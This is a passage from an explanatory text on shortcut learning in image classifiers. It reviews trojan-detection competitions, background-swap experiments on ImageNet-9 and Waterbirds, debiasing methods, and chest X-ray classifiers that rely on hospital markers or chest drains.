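The same network had four more object triggers, which the team kept secret for a competition. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the guesses from five entries. Entrants had no list of options, so the task was much closer to real discovery.

| Entry | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|
| TextCAVs | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2, an improved patch generator | 4 of 4 |
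| Prototype Generation, a form of feature visualization | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD, which refines a recovered trigger with an image generator | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE, the search for natural pictures | 1 of 4 |

*TextCAVs* (2024) doesn't require example pictures for each concept. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, to turn a word into a concept vector, so a user can test thousands of words quickly. The entrant asked a language model for a list of words and looked for concepts that affected the altered network but not an ordinary ImageNet network. RFLA-Gen2 also used differences from a clean network. Someone investigating dumbbells usually has no clean network to compare, because any network trained on the same photographs may have learned about the arms too. Entrants also knew that there were four triggers and that each was an object, whereas nobody knows in advance how many shortcuts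 a natural network has learned or whether they are objects.

Style triggers were hard to find in the competition, as they had been in 2023. Like the blur, they change the look of a large area without adding anything a person could name or point to.

In more recent tests, the methods come closer to finding shortcuts unaided. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) splits a trained network's activations into candidate concepts and uses gradients to identify the suspicious ones, without any labels for the cue. On two standard collections of photographs with known biases, suppressing those concepts substantially improved accuracy on the groups that the network had classified least accurately. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traces a prediction to particular regions of particular training pictures, and reports that this reveals patch shortcuts that ordinary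 heat maps miss.

### Are planted cues a fair test?

One objection to all these tests is that planted cues are unlike natural ones. A tag that appears on every picture of one class is a nearly perfect clue, whereas arms also appear in photographs of many other things. Casper and colleagues accept this but note that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so finding one may be much easier than real debugging. On this view, a method that fails on planted cues is unlikely to do better on natural ones, but success shows only that it can pass an easy test. Newer designs use weaker cues. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) places pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and makes a patch, the background or a colour cast match the class 50%, 80% or 95% of the time, where chance is 10%.

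In another way, the arm may be easier to find than a planted tag. Adebayo and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting unknown cues partly because they consider a user who has no pictures with the cue, and a heat map can't highlight a tag that isn't there. Most dumbbell photographs probably include an arm, so the user would have many chances to see it highlighted. Heat maps may have uncovered the tag on the horse photographs for the same reason, since it appeared on a fifth of them. But an arm looks less out of place in a picture of a dumbbell than a fork does in a picture of a cicada, so a viewer might see the arm highlighted and not suspect a problem.

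A second reply is that a method can help confirm a suspicion even if it can't discover anything. Adebayo and colleagues partly agree, and advise users to compute the heat map on pictures that contain the suspected cue, for the class that the cue is supposed to indicate. False alarms limit how much a heat map can confirm. Suppose that half of all networks rely on a certain cue, and that a heat map highlights it in 90% of those networks and in 60% of the others. Seeing the cue highlighted then raises the probability that a network relies on it from 50% to only 60%. TCAV suits this use better because it gave fewer false alarms.

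An explanation method is also easiest to replace when it is used to confirm a suspected cue. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on a tag can paste the tag onto other pictures and count how many labels change, which is how Adebayo and colleagues established what their networks relied on in the first place. An explanation is more valuable when the cue is hard to add or remove, or when nobody has thought of it yet.

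*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses an AI agent to form and test hypotheses about what a network relies on, and to describe its findings in words. The paper's benchmark contains 130 object-recognition models, each with a different planted dependency. Agents that reviewed and revised their own conclusions did consistently better than agents that did not.

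## Birds placed on the wrong background

If a classifier relies on an animal's surroundings, it should make more mistakes when the animal appears somewhere unfamiliar. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed photographs of cows to a commercial image tagger. For cows on an alpine pasture, its top label was "cow", with 99% confidence, but for cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" and no animal. To measure the effect, they used photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. A network trained on photographs from ten places in the American Southwest mislabelled 19% of other photographs from those places and 41% of photographs from nine new places. Cropping each photograph to a box around the animal removed most of the background and lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate was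 still more than twice as high in new places. New places also bring different lighting and cameras, so these figures don't show how much of the problem comes from the background. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the collection, together with photographs from the Serengeti, to test wildlife classifiers.

### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet

To measure the effect of the background by itself, researchers have to change it and leave the object alone. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this for nine broad classes that they assembled from 370 ImageNet classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Their collection, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures per class. They located each object with ImageNet's bounding boxes or with GrabCut, an algorithm that traces an object's outline, and made seven altered versions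 of the pictures:

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | black rectangle | unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | covered with copies of a strip of background | unchanged |
| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from another picture of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a picture of a random class |
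| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from a picture of the next class on the list |

Networks that trained only on backgrounds got roughly 40–50% of the original test pictures right, where guessing would give 11%. This shows that the backgrounds contain a lot of information about the class, but a network that trains on whole photographs might still ignore it. The results for three copies of ResNet-50 show that it doesn't (accuracy in percent):

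| Training pictures | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Only-FG | Only-BG-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 74 | 54 | 49 | 63 | 41 |
| Original, four times as many | 96 | 90 | 76 | 71 | 84 | 44 |
| Mixed-Rand | 73 | 71 | 72 | 71 | 75 | 15 |

The last two columns correspond to the racked dumbbells and the bare arms in the invented test set. After ordinary training, the network often recognized an object with no background, and often chose the right class when the picture had no object. However, it had to choose one of nine classes for every picture, so the 41% doesn't mean that it would still choose the right class from a background alone if it could answer "none of these".

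The most useful comparison is between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, because both contain a pasted object but the background fits the class only in Mixed-Same. Accuracy differs by 20 points for the network in the first row and 14 for the one in the second. The difference was 13 to 22 points among five networks trained on the larger set, and 6 to 14 among five trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the ImageNet networks relied less on backgrounds. Neither finer classes nor more training pictures accounted for it, and adversarially robust training didn't help.

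Training on random backgrounds removed nearly all of the reliance on background. The network in the third row scored between 71% and 75% on every version that showed the object, but it lost 13 points on ordinary photographs. Some of that loss comes from no longer using the real evidence that backgrounds provide, and some may come from training on pasted pictures and testing on natural ones.

### What cutting and pasting adds

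Pasting an object onto another background also changes the image in other ways. The first network's accuracy fell by 12 points even when the new background came from the object's own class. Xiao and colleagues point to rough edges around the pasted object and traces of the old background. Someone who compared accuracy on the original photographs with accuracy on Mixed-Rand would wrongly attribute this entire drop to the background.

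The pictures without objects are also flawed, because the covered rectangle still shows roughly how large the object was, and size is a clue to the class. A network trained only on objects against black got 23% of the Only-BG-T pictures right, about twice the rate of guessing.

Xiao and colleagues estimate that the first network needs the background for 35% of the test photographs. They count a photograph if the network classifies it correctly as taken but incorrectly when the object is placed on a random background, so errors caused by artefacts such as ragged outlines also count. The estimate is probably too high, because more than a third of the drop in accuracy from Original to Mixed-Rand already appears in Mixed-Same.

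They also looked for the opposite case, photographs in which the background causes the network to misclassify an object it recognizes on other backgrounds. These made up only 3% of the test set. In ordinary photographs the background helps much more often than it hurts, so it makes sense that trained networks rely on it.

The network does worse when someone chooses the background to mislead it. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network give the background's class instead of the object's. One background from an insect photograph made it label 52% of the other objects "insect". Those pictures contain no insect, so the background is a harmful spurious feature. However, the 87.5% figure comes from a search for the worst backgrounds, so it is weak evidence of how often a photograph would have such a background by chance.

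ImageNet networks with higher standard accuracy did better on every version of the pictures, including the backgrounds alone, so they were better at using the background. But their accuracy improved faster on the pictures with mismatched backgrounds, which means they also depended on the background less.

### Waterbirds

Nobody knows exactly how strongly backgrounds correlate with classes in ImageNet. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds in which they set this correlation themselves. They cut birds out of a collection of bird photographs along hand-drawn outlines and sorted them into waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, pelicans and mallards) and landbirds (all others). Then they pasted each bird onto a photograph of either water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf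 forest).

In the training set of 4,795 pictures, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. That gives four groups of very different sizes (published counts vary slightly):

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | about 3,500 | about 185 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | about 1,050 |

In the test set, each class appears equally often on both backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, starting from ImageNet weights, until it labelled every training picture correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 60.0%.

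The two figures can be so far apart because the average weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that set, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by about half a point. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained the same kind of network but calculated the average as the share of correct answers on the balanced test set. Their average was 88%, with 63% for the worst group. Comparing averages between papers would make these networks seem much more different than they are.

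Worst-group accuracy isn't a fixed property of the training pictures either. Sagawa and colleagues got very different values from ordinary training with different settings:

| Ordinary training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| until every training picture is right | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| with a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| stopped after one pass through the pictures | 93.8% | 6.7% |

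All three averages would look acceptable in a report, yet the third network misclassifies nearly every picture in its worst group. The first network had labelled all the mismatched training pictures correctly, so a perfect training score is no sign that a network has stopped relying on the background, since it may have memorized the exceptions.

Le and colleagues varied the share of mismatched pictures in training. They used ResNet-18, a smaller network, and tested it on the same birds against both backgrounds:

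| Mismatched share of training pictures | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 84% | 83% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 74% | 90% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 46% | 91% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 22% | 94% |

In the bottom row, moving the waterbirds from water to land lowers accuracy from 94% to 22%. Because the birds are the same, this drop directly measures the network's reliance on the background. A classifier that used only the background would have scored 0% on the mismatched birds, so even this network made some use of the bird. In the top row, with no correlation between bird and background, the network still got about one waterbird in six wrong, perhaps because waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training set. The background therefore accounts for only part of the shortfall in the worst group.

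Sagawa and colleagues proposed training on the worst group directly. If L_g(θ) is the average training error of a network with weights θ on group g, they look for

θ* = arg min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

so that a low error on the 3,500 easy landbirds can't make up for a high error on the 56 waterbirds on land. With well-chosen settings, accuracy on the worst group rose to 91.4% and the average fell to 93.5%, compared with 63.7% and 97.0% for ordinary training tuned in the same way. Simply drawing training pictures from the four groups equally often got most of the benefit, with 88.0% for the worst group. Both methods need to know the background of every training picture. They also need mismatched pictures to train on.

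### Replacing the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by replacing only the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way, as they had in their experiment with two-part pictures. They fitted the new layer to an equal number of held-out pictures from each group, using a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful activations to zero. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of worst-group training, and average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

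The activations therefore encoded the bird well enough to support a much better classifier, but the original last layer gave that information too little weight. Whether the model has learned the concept well enough depends on the decision being made. At 74.9%, the original classifier is not good enough to use on birds in odd places. The 92.9% figure matters more to someone deciding whether to train again from scratch, because retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set may be enough.

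Some of the knowledge of birds may again come from ImageNet, which has at least 52 classes of birds. The new last layer also learned from labelled birds on the wrong background, so the activations contained the distinction but didn't by themselves indicate whether the labels referred to the bird or the background. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, making the background the class and the bird the misleading cue, and got similar results.

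Replacing the last layer works less well when the lower layers encode the wanted feature poorly. Earlier researchers made pictures of objects with the shape of one class and the texture of another. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 21.4% of them by shape. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by training a new last layer on ImageNet pictures whose textures had been replaced, while training the whole network on those pictures gives 81.4%.

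It can also fail when the same activations respond to both features. Le and colleagues studied photographs of skin lesions in which a coloured patch appears next to nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. They pasted patches into test pictures of malignant lesions to see whether the network would miss more of them:

| ResNet-18 on malignant lesions | No patch | Patch added |
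|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 57% | 37% |
| last layer retrained on balanced groups | 75% | 51% |

Both figures improved, but the drop caused by the patch grew from 20 points to 24. The new layer made the network more likely to answer "malignant" without making it less sensitive to the patch, and accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 92% to 81%. Le and colleagues made Grad-CAM heat maps for single activations and found that some highlighted the patch in certain pictures and the lesion in others. Changing the weights in the last layer can't remove such an activation's response to the patch while keeping its response to the lesion. The maps are coarse, so they may overstate the mixing, but the 24-point drop doesn't depend on them.

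### When every bird matches its background

Worst-group training cannot help if every landbird in the training set is on land and every waterbird is on water, because two of the four groups are empty. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, built a version of Waterbirds like this, with 2,066 training birds. They used DINOv2, a vision transformer, and tested it on 256 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds.

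They added a second term to the training error. Let z be the activations for a picture at some layer, s(z) the logit, and v a direction of length 1 in which the activations move when the background changes. The training then minimizes

error + λ · average of (∇s(z) · v)²

The quantity in brackets is the directional derivative from TCAV, taken along the background direction. TCAV measures this derivative in a trained network, while here training pushes it towards zero. Squaring it prevents positive and negative effects in different pictures from cancelling out, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

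A small example shows how the penalty separates two classifiers that fit the training labels equally well. Let b be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let g be +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The score is w_b·b + w_g·g, and a positive score means "waterbird". In the training pictures b always equals g, so only the sum of the weights affects the score. The weights (w_b, w_g) = (1, 3) and (4, 0) therefore give the same score for every training picture. For a waterbird on land, the first pair gives 1 − 3 = −2, which is wrong, and the second gives 4, which is right. The penalty, λw_g², is 9λ for the first pair and 0 for the second, so training with it favors the second.

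Fel and colleagues prove a general version of this for a linear last layer on fixed activations. If some solution fits the labels as well as possible without using the direction v, any λ above zero yields such a solution. The proof doesn't cover a network whose lower layers are still training, so they had to test that case.

The direction is the average difference in activations across 64 birds, each pasted onto both backgrounds, with the land picture's activations subtracted from the water picture's. The bird is the same in both pictures, so the difference is mostly the effect of the background. While the whole network was training, the direction was recomputed every 100 steps.

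With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 51.6%. With the penalties, it was between 93% and 97.7%, depending on how the penalty measured the effect of the background. One version multiplies the derivative by the amount of background signal in the picture. Another replaces that signal with the one from a different picture and measures how much the logit changes. With the penalties at an earlier layer, worst-group accuracy ranged from 85.9% to 93.8%.

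The method still uses some counterexamples, because half of the 128 paired pictures show a bird on the wrong background. But 64 birds are enough, and nobody has to label which of them are waterbirds. Such pairs are easy to make when the collection was built by pasting birds onto backgrounds. For dumbbells, someone would have to photograph the same dumbbell with and without a hand on it, or edit the hand out and redraw the handle.

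Fel and colleagues also generated pictures that maximize each logit, as Google had done for the dumbbell. The pictures showed mostly tree branches and water after ordinary training, but mainly birds after training with a penalty. For waterbirds in front of land, the Grad-CAM heat maps spread over the background after ordinary training and concentrated on the bird when the penalty was used.

This is close to how Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested using their pictures in 2015, to help correct a training mishap. It also supplies the before-and-after comparison that the dumbbell case lacked. The pictures changed in line with the accuracy on swapped backgrounds, which is some evidence that they reflected what the network relied on. The accuracy is still the firmer result, because a picture full of birds wouldn't rule out a small remaining effect of the background, and the published examples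 cover only a few of the penalties.

### Detecting a background and changing it

How well the penalty works depends on the direction it uses. Fel and colleagues compared two directions, keeping the lower layers fixed and using the same penalty strength for both. The first was the difference of means, which is the average change in activations from one background to the other. The second came from a linear probe trained to tell land from water. Worst-group accuracy was about 90% with the difference of means and about 80% with the probe, even though the probe's direction detects the background best.

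The two directions differ because a probe uses the most reliable sign of the background, which may be only a small part of the background's effect on the activations. Suppose that switching from land to water raises one activation by 2 and another by 1. Other factors give the first activation a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. The difference of means is (2, 1). If the two activations vary independently, the best linear probe divides each change by that activation's variance, which gives (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). This probe gives almost all the weight to the second activation because it indicates the background more reliably.

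The probe's direction is the wrong one to penalize, however. A classifier with the weights (8, −1) has no slope along it, because 8 × 0.5 − 1 × 4 = 0, so the penalty is zero. But switching the background changes the classifier's logit by 8 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 15. If the penalty uses the difference of means instead, it is zero only when switching the background doesn't change the logit, as with the weights (1, −2).

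Fel and colleagues also tried a range of directions between these two kinds and beyond. The purest detection direction gave the lowest worst-group accuracy, 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose as the direction approached the difference of means, levelled off, then fell when the direction began to follow whatever varied most in the pictures.

The same distinction matters for TCAV, because its arm vector also comes from a linear classifier. In the example, the classifier with the weights (1, −2) does not use the background, but its slope along the probe's direction is 1 × 0.5 − 2 × 4 = −7.5. A TCAV test would therefore wrongly indicate that water counts against the class. A difference of means avoids this error only if the concept is all that differs between the two sets of pictures. If the pictures of arms came from gyms and the random pictures came from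 elsewhere, the difference would include the gym as well as the arms.

### Somebody has to name the unwanted feature

A penalized feature may persist in the network in another form, so a low penalty alone doesn't prove that the network has stopped using it. More fundamentally, people have to decide which feature is the wrong one. Fel and colleagues swapped the backgrounds and kept the birds. If they had done the reverse, the same procedure would have favoured a landscape classifier that fitted the training labels equally well.

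In another experiment, they used photographs of chainsaws to train one classifier to rely on the saw and another to rely on the wood. Covering the wood lowered the second classifier's logit by about 75%, while covering the saw hardly changed it. For the first classifier, covering the saw lowered the logit by about 63%. The method can produce either classifier, and the saw is the intended concept only because a person chose it. In an experiment on chest X-rays, they let an AI agent pick out the suspicious features, but the agent still needed a description of what should count as evidence.

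The groups used in training don't have to match the spurious feature exactly. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. Worst-group accuracy was 37.8% with ordinary training and 86.7% when they grouped the training photographs by hair colour and gender. When they replaced gender with a related feature, whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as glasses and smiling, worst-group accuracy was still 78.9%.

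Some methods try to do without any description. *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues) adds masks to a network so that only some regions of the picture contribute to the answer, and trains the masks with only the ordinary labels. For the hardest datasets, it gradually reduces the unmasked area to 35% or 25%. *AIM* assumes that a network forced to choose a few regions will choose the most dependable ones, and on Waterbirds the masked networks outperformed the same networks without masks. But when every bird matches its background, the labels give no reason to treat the bird as more dependable, so any advantage must come from something else, such as a bird fitting into a small region when a lake doesn't. An arm also fits into a small region, right next to the dumbbell, so masks of this kind might well keep both.

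## Chest X-rays that reveal the hospital or the treatment

Testing a classifier on pictures from another source can reveal its reliance on a cue that researchers didn't suspect, because a cue peculiar to the first source may be missing or misleading in the second. Swapping the background behind a bird, by contrast, requires researchers to suspect the background already. Researchers call the pictures from another source an external test set, and held-out pictures from the training source an internal test set. Hospitals suit external testing because each has its own scanners, patients and routines.

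### A pneumonia detector at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both together. They kept a third collection, 3,807 X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana, for testing.

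They measured performance by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease than to a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training source | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, mixed | Tested on Indiana |
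|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did significantly worse at the other. Their scores also fell in Indiana, but only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, so those smaller differences could be due to chance.

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 (last row) when the researchers mixed the two test sets, but within either hospital it did only about as well as a network trained on that hospital alone. The reason is probably that 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. A network that recognizes the hospital can raise the score of every Mount Sinai X-ray. This doesn't help it rank patients within Mount Sinai, but it greatly improves the ranking when patients from both hospitals are combined.

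A short calculation shows how much the hospital alone is worth. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the pneumonia X-rays in the two collections and 20.1% of the others. If a model ranks X-rays by hospital and nothing else, and ties count as half, then

AUC = ½ (1 + 0.915 − 0.201) ≈ 0.857

Zech and colleagues tried this on the test images and got 0.861. A model that uses no information from the lungs therefore scored higher than a network trained at Mount Sinai did on Mount Sinai's own patients (0.802).

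A network can exploit the hospital an X-ray came from only if it can identify that hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH test X-rays, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. Heat maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the tokens wouldn't solve the problem, because other parts of the image also reveal the hospital. When the researchers divided 100 NIH X-rays into 49 squares each, an average of 36 squares per X-ray were each enough by themselves to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that differences in image processing or compression could leave traces throughout the image.

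The problem can also arise within a single hospital, so using a network only where it was trained doesn't fully solve it. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could use the department as a clue to the diagnosis. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

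### Changing only the disease rates

Although the hospital can be identified from an X-ray, the pneumonia detector might not rely on it, so Zech and colleagues tested directly whether it does. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC on both, mixed | AUC in Indiana |
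|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the hospital was no clue to the disease, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test. As the rates moved apart, the internal score rose and the external score fell. The internal score rose whichever hospital had more of the disease, which is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital. The fall in the external score is less certain, because the 95% intervals for the worst Indiana result (0.55 to 0.73) and the balanced one (0.65 to 0.82) overlap.

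As with the arm in the physiotherapy clinic, relying on signs of which hospital took the X-ray becomes a problem when disease rates change or the network is used somewhere new.

The drop persists in newer architectures. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares networks trained on one of four public collections and tested on the others. All performed well on images from the collection they were trained on, but worse on the rest. When networks trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection, were tested on either of two American ones, the area under the precision-recall curve fell by more than 0.5 for every architecture. This measure also depends on how common each disease is in the test set, so a different mix of patients may account for part of the drop.

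### COVID-19 detectors

Both of Zech's training hospitals had patients with and without pneumonia, but many early COVID-19 detectors were trained on collections in which every positive X-ray came from one source and every negative one from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a detector to see what it had learned.

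Their positive examples were 408 X-rays other researchers had gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites. The negative examples came from the 112,120 X-rays in the NIH collection. Any consistent difference between the two sources, whether in cropping, lettering or the way patients stood, therefore predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues call this worst-case confounding. The same problem arises when a classifier is trained on birds that always match their backgrounds.

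The networks did very well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish X-rays and tested them on the first collection. They had expected a smaller drop because the Spanish positives and negatives came from one region and one research team, but performance again fell sharply. The Spanish positives still came from more hospitals than the negatives, and from a different period.

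They also checked other explanations. Simpler networks had the same problem, so network size wasn't the cause. The Spanish labels might have meant something different, because they came from laboratory tests and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

The researchers first used heat maps to find out what the detectors were using. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the left and right markers, the edges of the picture or the diaphragm. The researchers then trained a pair of generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and the reverse. The conversion changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, but it also altered the markers and borders. The detectors reliably gave the converted pictures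 the opposite label, which shows that the changes included features they relied on. This test doesn't separate the effect of the lungs from that of the markers.

The researchers also edited X-rays by hand. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative picture raised the log odds of COVID-19 for the negative picture by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered them for the positive picture by 5.63. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four raised the negative picture's score by more, while none lowered the positive picture's score by more. In another negative picture, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive collection, and the log odds rose by 6.57. Because these tests used individual pictures, they show that the markers and the shoulders can influence the result, but not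 how often they decide it.

The harm to patients was probably small. In a 2021 article from the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, DeGrave said it was safe to assume that clinical use of such detectors was "rare or nonexistent". Hospitals had installed at least one detector, but it wasn't clear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### What a drop in performance can mean

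A network can do worse elsewhere without relying on any shortcut. Suppose it ranks patients with severe pneumonia correctly 95% of the time and patients with mild pneumonia 70% of the time, at every hospital. If 80% of the cases at the first hospital are severe, its AUC there is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90

If only 20% are severe at the second hospital, the same network gets

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.75

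The network is the same in both places, and it looks at the lungs in each. Differences in labeling can have a similar effect. Zech and colleagues counted a Mount Sinai X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than in the other two collections. They note that a network can even perform better on outside data, for instance if a doctor picked clear examples for the external test.

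A drop therefore shows that some difference between the two sources matters, and there are usually many. Zech and colleagues identified one by changing only the disease rates, and DeGrave and colleagues identified another by moving a marker.

A detector whose performance doesn't drop at a new hospital may still be relying on shortcuts, because some shortcuts work everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or from back to front, at both old and new hospitals. If sick patients at every hospital are more likely to have their X-rays taken from the front, a detector that relies on this will pass the external test. They conclude that shortcuts partly explain even the half of the performance that remained when the detectors were tested on data from Spain.

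*A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports a detector with an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from its own source and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside collections. Because these results are so similar, the detector probably did not depend heavily on a local marker. It may have used the lungs, or something else that accompanies the disease in all four places. At its fixed threshold, the detector found only about half of the COVID-19 cases.

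Another approach is to look for shortcuts in the data before training a classifier on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* applies networks that respond to one property of a picture, such as its sharpness or contrast, to COVID-19 collections. If such a network can tell positive from negative X-rays, the property is a possible shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both possible shortcuts in COVIDx, an early collection compiled by computer scientists, but not in three collections compiled by medical professionals. Each network tests only one property, so those three collections could still contain other shortcuts.

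### The drain beside the collapsed lung

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, with air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. It can be fatal and is usually treated with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. A detector that has learned to find the tube will do well on patients who already have a drain but badly on those who still need treatment. Because hospitals everywhere use chest drains, testing the detector at another hospital may not reveal the problem.

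In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found this problem by dividing a class into parts. They call it hidden stratification when a label covers several distinct groups of patients without recording which group each patient belongs to.

They took a network that Zech had trained on the NIH X-rays, and a radiologist reviewed its mistakes. Many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded, for every collapsed lung in the test set, whether there was a drain. The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Drains were present in 80% of the cases, so the easier group dominated the overall score. (With the same healthy X-rays for comparison, the overall AUC should be the weighted average of the two, about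 0.91, so the three figures must come from slightly different comparisons.)

The share of positive calls that were correct also differed, at 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. Part of this gap may exist because there were only a quarter as many cases without drains. Even if the network had detected the same share of cases in both groups, with the same number of false alarms, that difference alone would have reduced 0.90 to 0.69.

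X-rays of collapsed lungs without a drain are like photos of dumbbells on a rack, because the object appears without its usual companion. But nobody edited the drain out of an X-ray while leaving the lung unchanged. Doctors tend to drain larger collapses, which may be easier to see anyway, so the difference between 0.94 and 0.77 is an imperfect measure of how much the network relies on the drain. The lower figure still matters to a doctor deciding whether to use the network, whatever its cause.

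A classifier's performance can also differ between groups of patients when there is no misleading cue. In another test, a hip-fracture detector found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which are harder to see. A low score for a subgroup therefore calls for the same caution as a low score at another hospital, though doctors can learn from it which patients are at risk.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the important groups in advance and label them in the test set, but they may leave one out. They can also review the network's errors, as the radiologist did, but they may miss a rare group. Finally, a program can sort the pictures of a class into clusters by their activations in the last layer and look for clusters with different error rates. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where drains were present in 84% of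 the cases in the cluster with few errors and 17% of those in the cluster with many. It largely failed to separate the groups the researchers already knew about in X-rays of limbs.

Hospital records don't always help, because they may omit the features that matter, such as whether an X-ray shows a drain. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that most methods for improving results on the worst-performing group assume that its members are already known, at least roughly.

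### Letting a language model look for the cue

Fel and colleagues tried to find the drain and other such cues with much less human labelling. They selected 1,152 training images from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. Half of the selected images showed a collapsed lung with a drain and the other half showed neither, so the drain perfectly predicted a collapsed lung in the training set. The researchers trained only a linear layer, using the 768 activations that a network already trained on chest X-rays produced for each image.

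A single activation rarely has a meaning that a person can name, because a network usually spreads each feature over many activations and uses each activation for many features. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a small network that learns a long list of directions d_i and rebuilds the activations z as a sum of a few of them:

z ≈ b + Σ_i a_i d_i

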